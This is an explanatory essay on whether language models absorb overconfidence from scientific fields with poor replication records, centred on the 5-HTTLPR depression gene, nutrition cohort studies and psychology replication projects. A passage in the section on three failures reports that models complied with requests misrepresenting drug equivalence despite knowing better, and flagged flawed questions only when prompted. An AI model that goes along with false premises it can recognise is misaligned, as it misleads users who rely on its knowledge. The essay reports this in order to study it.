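# Do language models inherit overclaiming from scientific literatures that replicate poorly?

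## What does it mean for a model to inherit a field's overclaiming?

Large language models learn most of their science from journal papers and the news stories, textbooks and web pages that repeat them. Some of this text overclaims, meaning that it presents a finding as more certain, larger or more general than the evidence supports. In a few fields, including parts of psychology and nutrition research and the search for single genes behind psychiatric illness, later tests supported many published claims less well than the papers' tone suggested. Models may have learned the confidence of those literatures along with their content. Whether they have is an empirical question that needs to be stated carefully.

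For example, a reader of the 2000s literature would have concluded that a variant in the serotonin-transporter gene, known as 5-HTTLPR, raises the risk of depression, at least for people under stress. The gene was an obvious candidate because it codes for a protein that common antidepressants block. In July 2003 *Science News about Depression*, a news page of the US National Institute of Mental Health, ran the headline "Gene More Than Doubles Risk Of Depression Following Life Stresses". Among people who had gone through several stressful events in five years, 43 percent of those with one version of the gene became depressed, compared with 17 percent of those with another. Scientific American's *Gene Variant Helps Stop Stress from Becoming Depression* made the same "more than doubles" claim. By 2019 there were some 450 studies of the variant, most of them positive, according to Slate Star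 Codex's blog essay *5-HTTLPR*.

Later, larger tests found little or no effect of the variant on depression risk, even in people under stress. NIMH's *Much Touted “Depression Risk Gene” May Not Add to Risk After All* (2009), published six years after the headline, reported that researchers had pooled 14 studies with 14,250 participants and found no effect of the variant, alone or in combination with stress. *The serotonin theory of depression* (Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the whole area and found no association in the two largest and best tests. One of those two, *Collaborative meta-Analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction* (2017), allows for at most a modest effect in stressed people, and only in limited situations.

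Both readers would be reporting their sources faithfully. A language model's training text includes both sets of sources, and the older set is large and confidently worded.

### Why a significant result can be wrong

The older papers relied on p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the study's if there were no real effect and the statistical model's other assumptions held. Researchers conventionally call a result "significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. A p-value is not the probability that the finding is false, though people often read it that way, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

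Effect size is a separate quantity, and genetic studies usually express it as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the 43 and 17 percent of 2003 correspond to odds of about 0.75 and 0.20. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of roughly 3.7, where 1 would mean no difference. Moncrieff and colleagues list several older meta-analyses (pooled analyses of many studies) that linked the variant to depression with odds ratios between about 1.1 and 1.4. An odds ratio of 1.16 would raise a risk of 17 percent to about 19 percent. "The gene raises the risk of depression" is a fair summary of both 3.7 and 1.16, so a reader who gets only that sentence can't tell which odds ratio it describes.

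Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and small effects need large samples to reach adequate power. Slate Star Codex relays a calculation that detecting even the strongest single variants for depression takes about 34,000 people, while the median earlier study had 345. A study that small will nearly always miss a real effect of that size. When it does find a significant effect, its estimate has to be far too large, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant.

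Publication bias, the tendency for journals to publish positive results more often than null ones, also distorts a literature. Suppose twenty teams each test a variant that does nothing. On average, one of them gets a p-value below 0.05 by luck. If only that team publishes, the literature on the variant consists of one positive study. The bias is milder in practice but has the same kind of effect. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 systematic review, points to another source of false positives. Gene-by-environment studies often used modest samples and left researchers free to choose among outcomes and analyses, which gave each team several chances to get a positive result by luck.

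The usual check on a published claim is replication, which means testing it again on new data. A field's replication rate is the share of retested claims that succeed by a stated criterion, most often a significant effect in the original direction. A field's replication record can also inform judgments about papers that nobody has retested. The same 2026 review notes that depression risk is spread over very many variants with tiny effects, so readers can judge a large effect of one common variant unlikely before reading the paper that reports it. Discounting means lowering one's confidence in a claim, or shrinking its estimated effect, because of what is known about its source. Careful geneticists now discount single-gene claims about depression almost automatically.

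### How a model learns, and how to score its confidence

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and nothing in that objective marks which claims survived later tests. The model learns to predict both a paper and its refutation, and hundreds of later papers may repeat the original claim. Even retracted papers, which journals have formally withdrawn, can remain in the training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, an open corpus of scientific papers, for 38,422 retracted papers and estimated that the corpus contained about 12,229 of them, or roughly one in three. Retractions are at least publicly recorded, whereas a paper that fails to replicate usually stays in the literature with no notice attached to it.

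Once a model has learned from the literature, post-training uses example answers, ratings or automatic scores to shape how it answers. This can make its answers more or less confident on every topic, whatever the literature was like. So an answer's tone alone isn't enough to tell whether its confidence came from the literature or from post-training.

Probabilities are easier to work with than tone. If a model gives a probability that each of many claims holds up, and the outcomes are available, two properties separate out. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: among claims that get 0.8, about 80 percent should hold. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that hold than to claims that don't. The Brier score mixes the two. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $\theta_i$,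 which is 1 if the claim held and 0 if it failed:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\theta_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Here is how it works for four claims, of which the first two held up and the last two failed:

| Stated probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.41 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.36 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
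| 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.09 |

The top row shows the forecasts of a reader who believed every abstract. The forecasts in the next row rank the claims perfectly but still score worse than a constant 0.5, because they give 0.85 to two claims that failed to replicate.

Real models can also sort claims well and still be poorly calibrated, and their errors do not always run toward too much belief. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of related experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true; half of the hypotheses were. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three times in four, but their Brier scores were no better than that of a constant 0.5 because their probabilities were too low. The team then post-trained an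 open model on scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, including the Brier score. The best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked such pairs correctly about 82 percent of the time.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a model answers the 5-HTTLPR question with a confident yes. Several different things could have gone wrong.

The model may assign a high probability to a claim that did not hold up. Perhaps positive papers dominate its training text, or perhaps the text includes the correction but the model never connected it to the claim. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) prints one example, in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave a confident answer that did not properly account for later corrections. One example shows only that the failure occurs. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published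 Articles have been Retracted?*, measured something close to how often models have no trace of a correction. Three open-weight models, working offline from titles and abstracts, wrongly classed 82 to 88 percent of 161 high-profile retracted papers as not retracted.

A model may also state an uncertain claim too firmly, even when the claim might be true. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, a 2022 meta-analysis, pooled 22 published studies and found that the variant and stress interact, with an odds ratio of 1.14 and a 95 percent interval from 1.03 to 1.27. The effect appeared for chronic but not acute stress, and results varied a good deal between studies. If a model summarizes this as "the short version of the gene makes people vulnerable to stress", the summary has a real source and isn't outright false, but it omits the small size of the effect,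 the restriction to chronic stress, the disagreement between studies and the large tests that found no interaction. A true-or-false quiz would miss this error. Detecting it requires either asking the model for probabilities or comparing its wording with the evidence.

The remaining possibility is that the model has the information about the failed replication but doesn't use it. Such a model would answer correctly when asked directly what the large tests found, but ignore them when asked for advice about depression risk. The nearest measurements concern other kinds of error. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected science questions with a fatal flaw, such as a false premise or contradictory conditions. Four models flagged the flaw in 10 to 35 percent of cases when the prompt simply asked for an answer, 25 to 49 percent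 when it included a mild hint, and 75 to 95 percent when it asked whether the question had a problem.

Every question in that test set was flawed, so a model that tends to find fault when invited to would also score well, and the gap may overstate what the models recognised. The models, which include GPT-4, are also old by now, but Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, found a similar pattern in five frontier models of that year. The requests misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to each other, and the models complied up to 100 percent of the time although they had the knowledge to see the mistake. Better prompts and further training brought rejection rates close to perfect, which is evidence against the idea that the models lacked the facts.

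Researchers can tell these failures apart by asking the same model separately for its ordinary answer, for a probability, and for what later studies found. The distinction matters because adding replication data to the training corpus would help a model that lacks the information but might not help one that already has it.

Fabricated citations are not inherited overclaiming, because an invented reference has no original in the literature for a model to inherit. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a position paper on AI systems that do research, cites an early test in which only 7 percent of the references in medical text from ChatGPT were fully accurate. It contrasts this problem with a thought experiment about ego depletion, the idea that using self-control drains it for a while, which found little support in a large multi-laboratory replication. A system that retrieved only the earlier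 papers could write a fluent research proposal on ego depletion in which every citation is real. The error would come from the evidence it retrieved.

The other is general overconfidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a small language model that runs on the user's device and found that its confidence was near 100 percent almost regardless of whether its factual answers were right. A model like that will be too sure about candidate genes, but it will also be too sure about river lengths and election dates, so the genetics literature is not the cause.

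### What would count as inheritance

If a model has inherited overclaiming, it should be more overconfident about fields whose published claims were more confident than their replication record justified. That extra overconfidence should also change when the training text changes.

Chauhan offers a measure of how far a field's published confidence outran its record, the "null result gap":

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{presented as a success}) - \Pr(\text{holds up})$$

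Both probabilities are taken over the hypotheses in the published literature. For psychology, Chauhan puts the first at about 0.92 and the second at 0.36, the share of 100 studies that replicated in one large project. The gap is 0.56, which Chauhan treats as an order-of-magnitude estimate. A matching quantity for a model is its excess confidence, which is the average probability it assigns to a field's claims minus the share of those claims that held up.

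A correlation between the two numbers across fields isn't enough to show inheritance. Suppose a model assigns 0.8 to every scientific claim. Its excess confidence is 0.05 in a field where 75 percent of claims hold up and 0.44 in a field where 36 percent do. The excess is larger in the weaker field, as inheritance predicts, even though the model has absorbed nothing about either field. The correlation appears because both numbers are calculated from the replication rate. Better evidence would come from comparing two fields with similar replication rates whose papers differ in how firmly they state their claims, and finding that the model is more confident where the papers are. Adding failed replications to the training text, or removing them, and measuring whether the model's confidence in that field changes would be a still stronger test.

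Replication rates are also less certain than they look. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) argues that tallies of pass-or-fail verdicts assume exact repetitions, which laboratories rarely achieve. If the true rate varies even a little between experiments, further replications cannot reduce the uncertainty of the average below a certain level. Taken at full strength, the argument would rule out ranking fields by replication rate. It is weaker where a very large test has settled an individual claim. For 5-HTTLPR and lifetime depression, one of the two large tests that Moncrieff and colleagues relied on gives an odds ratio of 1.00 with an interval from 0.95 to 1.05. This estimate has a stated precision and needs no pass-or-fail verdict. A study of inheritance would benefit from using such claims wherever they exist.

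Right or wrong answers alone are weak evidence of whether a model has inherited a field's overclaiming. A model may affirm the 5-HTTLPR claim because the user's question presupposed it, because post-training rewarded direct answers, or because the model is overconfident about everything. It could also reject the claim only because it memorised the refutation, which is well known and has a blog essay devoted to it, while still accepting claims about many lesser-known genes whose literatures were no better.

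## How far do published claims outrun replication?

The first papers on 5-HTTLPR were fairly cautious. The variant has a short and a long form, and *Association of anxiety-related traits with a polymorphism in the serotonin transporter gene* (1996) reported that cells with the short form make less of the transporter protein. In two samples totalling 505 people, the variant accounted for 3 to 4 percent of the variation in anxiety-related personality traits. *A novel functional polymorphism within the promoter of the serotonin transporter gene* (Collier, Stöber and colleagues, 1996) looked at affective disorders, which include depression and bipolar disorder. Its title refers only to a "possible role" in susceptibility.

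These were candidate-gene studies, which test one or a few genes that researchers have picked in advance based on a theory. Later attempts to tie the variant directly to depression gave mixed results, and the 2003 study behind the headlines tested a possible reason, that the variant matters only under stress. The researchers counted stressful events between the ages of 21 and 26 in 847 members of a New Zealand birth cohort and assessed depression at 26. They found no direct link between the variant and depression, but they did find an interaction, meaning that stressful events predicted depression more strongly in people with a short copy. The interaction had a p-value of 0.02 for self-reported symptoms and 0.056 for a diagnosis of major depression, which is just above the usual threshold.

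The famous contrast between 43 and 17 percent came from a small part of that sample. Among people with four or more stressful events, only 23 had two short copies and only 29 had two long copies, so the percentages correspond to about 10 people and 5 people. From those counts alone, the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1 to 13. The researchers' own tests used the whole cohort, so their evidence was stronger than this comparison, but newspapers printed the comparison. The paper also warned that it was too early to speculate about clinical uses before anyone had replicated the result. By 2009, according to NIMH, some researchers had proposed selling the gene test to the public as a predictor of depression.

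### Hundreds of studies and two kinds of meta-analysis

The follow-up studies mostly came out positive. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment* reviewed 315 papers on gene-by-environment interactions in behavior and mental health, published between 2002 and early 2015, and found that about 67 to 83 percent reported a significant interaction. About 70 percent of the papers used samples that also appeared in other reports, so the findings were less independent than the number of papers implies. Researchers extended the work on 5-HTTLPR to insomnia, post-traumatic stress, the response to antidepressants and proneness to nostalgia, an example that Slate Star Codex singles out.

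Duncan and Keller (2011) reviewed 103 studies from the first decade of this research in psychiatry and found that 96 percent of novel findings were significant, compared with 27 percent of replication attempts. The replication attempts with null results had larger samples than those with significant results. If the effects were real, the larger studies should have detected them more often.

Pooling the studies did not settle the matter, because the result depended on which studies were included. For the null meta-analysis described earlier, *Interaction between the serotonin transporter gene (5-HTTLPR), stressful life events, and risk*, Risch, Herrell and colleagues (2009) started from 26 studies and combined the 14 that measured genotype, stress and depression in comparable enough ways. They also reanalyzed the original data from 10 of the studies. Stressful events themselves raised the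 odds of depression by about 40 percent in the pooled data. The 2003 team disputed the null result, as Discover's *Scientist Smackdown* reported at the time. Later meta-analyses by Karg and colleagues (2011), Sharpley and colleagues (2014) and Bleys and colleagues (2018) each pooled more than 50 published studies and found an interaction.

For their collaborative meta-analysis, one of the two large tests mentioned earlier, Culverhouse and colleagues instead recruited research groups that held suitable data, with 38,802 participants in all, and fixed the analysis in advance. They included a group's data whether or not that group had ever published a positive result.

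| Analysis | What it pooled | Interaction of variant and stress |
|---|---|---|
| Risch and colleagues (2009) | 14 studies, 14,250 people | Odds ratio 1.01 (0.94 to 1.10) |
| Karg and colleagues (2011) | 54 studies, 40,749 people | p = 0.00002 |
| Sharpley and colleagues (2014) | 81 studies, 55,269 people | p = 0.0000009 |
| Bleys and colleagues (2018) | 51 studies, 51,449 people | Odds ratio 1.18 (1.09 to 1.28) |
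| Culverhouse and colleagues | 21,135 people in the main analysis | Odds ratio 1.05 (0.91 to 1.21) |

The tiny p-values in the middle of the table are less impressive than they look. A meta-analysis of published results inherits whatever selection produced them, and adding more selected studies makes the p-value smaller without reducing the selection. The figures that Moncrieff and colleagues collected point the same way. I², the share of the variation between studies that goes beyond chance, was 52 percent for Bleys and colleagues and zero for the main analysis by Culverhouse and colleagues. The two pools contained different studies, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is what one would expect if much of the disagreement between studies came from how teams analyzed and reported their data.

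### The test in very large samples

A 2019 study in the American Journal of Psychiatry, the subject of the Slate Star Codex essay, examined the whole class of claims at once. It identified 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. For 16 of these, most of the research concerned a single variant. The study tested those variants in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, using eight definitions of depression and several kinds of adversity, including childhood abuse, recent trauma and poverty.

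The threshold was a lenient p-value of 0.003. A genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests very many variants across the genome, normally requires one below 0.00000005. Only one of the 16 variants, in a gene called COMT, met the 0.003 threshold for a direct effect, and that effect was a change of under 2 percent in a symptom score. No variant met it for an interaction with adversity. As a group, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes were.

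Defenders of the candidate-gene literature reasonably complained that studies with huge samples usually rely on crude measurement. A questionnaire that asks people to remember their worst years is a poor substitute for an interview. But the 2019 team's simulations showed that even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports had been random, a sample of that size would almost certainly have detected any effect large enough for the small studies to find. The measures were also good enough to detect the accepted link between childhood trauma and depression, with trauma multiplying the odds of depression by about 1.66. The interaction between childhood trauma and 5-HTTLPR had an odds ratio of 0.99. One weakness is that the main dataset did not measure 5-HTTLPR directly, so the team inferred it from neighboring variants, with a match rate of about 92 percent or better in people for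 whom they could check.

One remaining published defense is that 5-HTTLPR interacts with chronic stress but not acute stress. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, the 2022 meta-analysis, found an odds ratio of 1.43 for chronic stress and 1.01 for acute stress, and attributed the conflicting results to this difference. This might be right, but the subgroup consists of published studies, so it is subject to publication bias. Childhood abuse and poverty are also fairly lasting stresses, and the 2019 study found no interaction with either.

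### Why one gene was unlikely to matter so much

Geneticists had reason to be suspicious before 2019. The 1996 anxiety paper attributed 7 to 9 percent of the inherited variation in the traits it studied to the variant. About twelve variants of that size would account for all of that variation, leaving none for the rest of the genome. In UCSF's *Depression Gene Risk Doubted* (2009), Risch said more generally that the more factors contribute to a behavior, the less likely any one of them is to stand out.

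The GWAS *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations implicating cell types* (2025) compared 688,808 people with major depression with 4.4 million controls. It found 697 associations that cleared the strict threshold, and its model estimated that about 6 percent of common variants contribute to depression. Geneticists call such a trait polygenic. A score that added up the effects of variants across the genome explained at most 5.8 percent of the variation in liability to depression. The 1996 paper had credited one variant with 3 to 4 percent of the variation in a different trait. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, but it would be very strange for one variant to explain more than half as much variation as the entire score.

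Individual effects are correspondingly small. The strongest variant in an earlier GWAS of depression, with about 480,000 people, had an odds ratio of 1.044, which would raise a 15 percent lifetime risk to 15.6 percent. *Robust Findings From 25 Years of PTSD Genetics Research* concludes that candidate-gene researchers typically picked the wrong variants and assumed effects that were too large.

But the old studies did pick at least one gene that is associated with depression. DRD2, which codes for a dopamine receptor, was one of the 18 old candidates, and in the 2025 GWAS it had the strongest association of the 18,737 genes in a gene-level test. The DRD2 variant that most of the old studies examined did not pass the 2019 test. So a reader who has learned that candidate-gene claims about depression are false would be right about nearly all of the published findings, but wrong to conclude that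 DRD2 has nothing to do with depression.

*Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* (Dumas-Mallet, Button and colleagues, 2016) compared first reports of 663 biomedical associations, covering 12 diseases, with later meta-analyses. A significant first report counted as replicated if the meta-analysis was also significant and the first estimate was less than double the pooled one. The replication rate was 6.3 percent for psychiatric genetics and 86.4 percent for cognitive and behavioral studies. The second rate is high given psychology's reputation for poor replication, but most of those studies compared patients with healthy people, often on cognitive tests in schizophrenia, where the differences are large. Sample size and the true size of the effect predicted replication, but the journal's impact factor and the year of publication did not.

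The comparison probably flatters every field somewhat, because the later meta-analyses draw on published studies too.

### Nutrition, where direct replication is rare

Nutrition epidemiology has no equivalent of the 2019 study. Its main tool is the cohort study, in which researchers ask many people what they eat, wait years or decades, and compare the health of those who ate more of something with those who ate less. Other teams do repeat these studies with other cohorts, but if the new cohort shares a bias with the first, it will reproduce the same wrong result.

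Confounding is the bias that worries people most. People who eat a lot of red meat also tend to smoke more and exercise less, and either could produce a link between meat and early death. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured, and the adjustment is imperfect when the measurements are poor.

Diet is hard to measure. Freedman and colleagues (2014) pooled five studies that checked questionnaires against biological markers of energy and protein intake. Food-frequency questionnaires, the standard instrument in large cohorts, underestimated energy intake by 28 percent on average, and reported energy intake correlated with true intake at only 0.21. Random error usually pulls an association toward zero, so it can hide or distort a real effect. Errors related to body weight or health-consciousness can bias the result in either direction. The correlation was higher, at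 0.41, for protein as a share of energy, and defenders of the method fairly point out that researchers rarely use it to study total calories.

Schoenfeld and Ioannidis (2013), in *Is everything we eat associated with cancer?*, picked 50 common ingredients at random from a cookbook and found studies of cancer risk for 40 of them. Of 264 estimates from single studies, 191 were reported as evidence that the food raised or lowered the risk, although three quarters of all the estimates had weak statistical support or none. Typically, a claimed increase more than doubled the risk and a claimed decrease roughly halved it. In meta-analyses of the same foods, the median relative risk was 0.96, or nearly no effect. Statistically significant estimates were also more likely than others to appear in abstracts, so any reader, human or model, who mostly sees abstracts will see a disproportionate share of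 them.

*Grilling the data* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of analysis can affect the answer to a single question. The team listed the ways in which published studies had analyzed unprocessed red meat and mortality, then ran 1,208 plausible combinations on one US survey of about 10,000 people. This method, called specification-curve analysis, shows the full range of results that defensible choices would have given. The median hazard ratio was 0.94, which indicates a slightly lower death rate among people who ate more meat. Only 48 of the analyses were statistically significant, of which 40 associated meat with lower mortality and the other 8 with higher mortality. A team could therefore have published either conclusion. Because the survey is small for this purpose and records only a day or two of each person's diet, the results are weak evidence about whether meat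 is harmful and better evidence of how much researchers' choices can change a finding.

Randomized trials are the closest thing to an outside check on observational claims, because assigning treatment by chance guards against confounding. In the best-known conflict between the two, observational studies found less lung cancer among people who ate more beta-carotene, but a Finnish trial of 29,133 male smokers found 18 percent more lung cancer among those given beta-carotene supplements than among those who were not. Young and Karr (2011) collected 52 claims from observational studies, many about vitamins, that 12 randomized trials later tested. The trials confirmed none of the claims, and five results were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Young and Karr did not select the claims systematically, so zero out of 52 is not an estimate of the field's replication rate.

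The field's defenders reasonably answer that a beta-carotene pill differs from a carrot, that results in smokers may not apply to everyone, and that a trial of a few years can miss what a diet does over thirty. If so, some of the conflicting studies addressed different questions. Schwingshackl and colleagues (2021) systematically matched pooled trials with pooled cohort studies for 97 pairs of a dietary factor and an outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as death or a diagnosis, they divided the risk ratio from the trials by the one from the cohorts. The average result was 1.09, with an interval from 1.04 to 1.14, and differences in the people, the exposure and the outcome accounted for much of the disagreement.

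That is a much better record than the most alarming accounts suggest, but a difference of this size matters more when the claimed effect is small. If cohort studies find that a food cuts risk by 15 percent, a risk ratio of 0.85, multiplying by 1.09 gives about 0.93, which removes about half of the benefit. Many claims about food are of roughly that size. The ratio also varies widely around its average, with a prediction interval of 0.81 to 1.46 for a new pair.

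The dispute affects dietary advice. In 2019 a panel called NutriRECS used the usual standards for medical evidence to assess research on red and processed meat, rated its certainty as low, and suggested that adults keep eating as much of both as they already did. Prominent nutrition researchers objected strongly, and some asked the journal to hold the papers back. They argued, among other things, that almost any evidence about lifelong diet will get a low rating under standards designed for drug trials. Both sides had access to much the same cohort results and agreed that the estimated effects were small.

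Overclaiming in nutrition differs from overclaiming in candidate-gene research. Most of the associations are probably there in the data, but the step from "people who eat this live longer" to "eating this makes people live longer" is doubtful. Cofield and colleagues (2010) examined 525 observational papers on obesity and nutrition and found that 31 percent used causal language in the title or abstract that the design couldn't justify. A good answer about red meat would keep the association but express less confidence that it is causal, whereas a good answer about 5-HTTLPR would drop the effect almost entirely.

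### Psychology and the social sciences

Psychologists have done more direct replication than researchers in either of these fields. In the best-known project, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where it could. Significant results were reported in 97 percent of the original studies but only 36 percent of the replications. The average effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Findings from cognitive psychology replicated about twice as often as those from social psychology.

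SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from economics and education to criminology and psychology. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarizes three papers that the program published in Nature in April 2026. Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 164 of the sampled papers with independent data and succeeded for 49 percent, counting a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so the typical effect explained about 6 percent of the variation in the original papers and 1 percent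 in the replications.

Two other SCORE papers reanalyzed existing data instead of collecting new data. Miske and colleagues could obtain the data for only 24 percent of 600 papers. They tried to reproduce the published numbers for 143 papers and succeeded at least approximately for 74 percent, rising to 91 percent where the original authors had shared both data and code. Aczel and colleagues gave each of 100 papers to at least five analysts, who chose their own methods. The direction of the findings held up better than their size. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses came close to the original estimate, but the analysts reached the same conclusion as the original paper 74 percent of the time and the opposite conclusion only 2 percent of the time.

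No social science was consistently more repeatable than the others across the three approaches, and a paper's results on one kind of check did little to predict its results on another. On this evidence, it would be a poor rule to discount claims by discipline, such as by trusting economics over psychology. The large gaps appear between types of study, such as small candidate-gene studies and comparisons of patients with healthy people. In SCORE, people also forecast the outcomes better than machines did.

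Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports to study how published results come to look so good, which replication rates don't directly show. In a Registered Report, the journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing before anyone knows the results, so a null result can't prevent publication. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of 152 ordinary papers and 44 percent of 71 Registered Reports.

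A little algebra shows how odd the 96 percent is. If a share $h$ of the hypotheses is true, the studies have power $w$, and false hypotheses pass 5 percent of the time, then the share of positive results in an honest and complete literature is

$$h\,w + 0.05\,(1-h)$$

For 96 percent of results to be positive, practically every hypothesis would have to be true and practically every study would need power of 96 percent or more. If half of the hypotheses were true, even perfect power would produce only 52.5 percent positive results, assuming a 5 percent false-positive rate. Psychology studies have far less power than that, so null results must be going unreported, either because studies are not published or because researchers choose which analysis to report.

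The comparison is observational, and researchers may choose the Registered Report format for their riskier ideas. Many Registered Reports are also replications, often of findings that someone already doubted. But even in Registered Reports of original research, only about half of the first hypotheses were supported, and riskier ideas are unlikely to explain the whole gap between that and 96 percent.

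### What counts as a failure

The 36 percent from 2015 is one of several figures that the same data can yield. The Open Science Collaboration also reported that the original effect fell inside the replication's 95 percent confidence interval in 47 percent of cases, and that 68 percent of effects were significant when the original and replication were combined, on the generous assumption that the originals had no bias. Patil, Peng and Leek (2016) found that 77 percent of replications fell within the range predicted from the original study, given the sampling error in both. That test is easy to pass when the original study was small, because the predicted range is then very wide.

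Sample size matters as much as the criterion. Suppose that a study finds an effect with a p-value of exactly 0.05, and another team repeats it. The chance of a significant result in the same direction depends on the true effect and on how many people the second team recruits:

| True effect | Same sample size | Four times as large | Ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as reported | 50% | 97.5% | nearly 100% |
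| Half as large | 16% | 50% | 87% |
| None | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the top left cell, the original study was exactly right, and the replication still fails half the time. In the middle row, the effect is real but overstated, and the replication rate ranges from 16 to 87 percent, depending on the budget.

Besides the old candidates, the 2019 depression study tested the 16 strongest variants from a large GWAS in separate data. Three replicated, a rate of 19 percent, which is far lower than psychology's. But the effects were so small that the researchers expected only two to seven to replicate even if all 16 were genuine, so three was within the expected range. A model that learned the 19 percent rate without the statistical power of the replications would wrongly conclude that GWAS findings are unreliable.

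### The objection from changed conditions

A replication always differs from the original study in some way, and if an effect depends on the setting, failing to find it in a different one doesn't refute it. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) focused their criticism of the 2015 project on such differences. In one of their examples, the original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replication asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. They also found that replications succeeded about 60 percent of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan beforehand, compared with about 15 percent when they had not.

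The endorsement figures could also mean that authors with shaky findings are quicker to find fault with a plan to test them. In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole and colleagues (2020) tested whether better protocols would produce stronger results. They took ten of the studies whose original authors had raised concerns about the 2015 replication and wrote improved protocols, which went through formal peer review with expert feedback. Several laboratories then ran both the old and the improved version of each study. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the improved ones, compared with 0.37 in the original papers. For these ten studies at least, flawed protocols were not the main reason the replications found weaker effects.

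*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) tested the broader idea that effects depend on the setting. It repeated 28 psychology studies in 125 samples across 36 countries and territories, and 15 of the effects replicated. If the other 13 depended on local conditions, they should have appeared strongly in some places and not in others. Some effects did vary between samples, but these were mostly the large ones that had replicated. Of the effects that averaged close to zero, only one clearly varied.

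Slate Star Codex makes a similar point about 5-HTTLPR. Hundreds of papers worked out the mechanisms, moderators and treatment implications of an effect that studies with very large samples don't detect at all. Context can't easily explain this, though it can explain why an effect appears in one laboratory and not in the next.

The objection still has merit, because conditions do differ, a single failed replication is often weak evidence, and some effects surely are local. But if a finding holds only for Israeli students thinking about the army, then a paper that stated it as a fact about people in general claimed too much, even if its data were sound. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that every psychology paper include a statement of the people, materials and settings to which its authors expect the result to apply. Replication teams would then know in advance which differences matter,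 and the limits of the claim would be in the text that later readers learn from.

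## How much should a published finding be discounted?

A model can trust a literature too much or too little, and telling which requires an estimate of how much confidence a published finding deserves. The simplest estimate comes from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, who sorts hypotheses into true and false and needs three numbers. The prior odds $R$ are the number of true hypotheses for every false one among those that a field tests. The other two are the studies' power $w$ and the significance threshold $\alpha$, which is also the chance that a study of a false hypothesis gets a significant result. So for every false hypothesis tested, a field can expect $wR$ true positives and $\alpha$ false ones, and

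$$\Pr(\text{true}\mid\text{significant})=\frac{wR}{wR+\alpha}$$

With even prior odds, power of 0.8 and the usual threshold of 0.05, a significant finding is true 94 percent of the time. But power can't exceed 1, so a significant result at that threshold multiplies the prior odds by at most 20. A hypothesis that was very unlikely before the study is probably still unlikely after it.

### The same genes under two thresholds

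Suppose that geneticists test 100,000 variants for a link with depression, that 100 of them (1 in 1,000) have a real effect, and that each test has a power of 0.5. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows how many variants would pass various tests.

| What the reader knows | Real variants that pass | Other variants that pass | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One study, p below 0.05 | 50 | 4,995 | 1% |
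| One study, p below 5 in 100 million | 50 | 0.005 | over 99.9% |
| At least 1 of 10 studies has p below 0.05 | 99.9 | 40,086 | 0.2% |
| At least 3 of 10 do | 95 | 1,149 | 8% |
| At least 5 of 10 do | 62 | 6 | 91% |

A candidate-gene result at p below 0.05 would be true about 1 percent of the time, while a hit at the genome-wide threshold (second row) would almost certainly be true. But keeping power at 0.5 under the stricter threshold takes nearly eight times as many people. With the original sample, power would fall to about 0.0002, and the geneticists would most likely find nothing.

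Geneticists chose their thresholds partly by this kind of reasoning. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, describe how the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a British research group, chose its threshold in 2007. The group put the odds against any given variant being truly associated at 100,000 to 1, assumed power of 0.5, and wanted a reported hit to be true with odds of 10 to 1. These figures give a threshold of 5 in 10 million. Virtually all of the 21 associations the group reported have replicated. Today's threshold is ten times stricter, and *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* explains it more simply, as 0.05 divided by a million independent tests.

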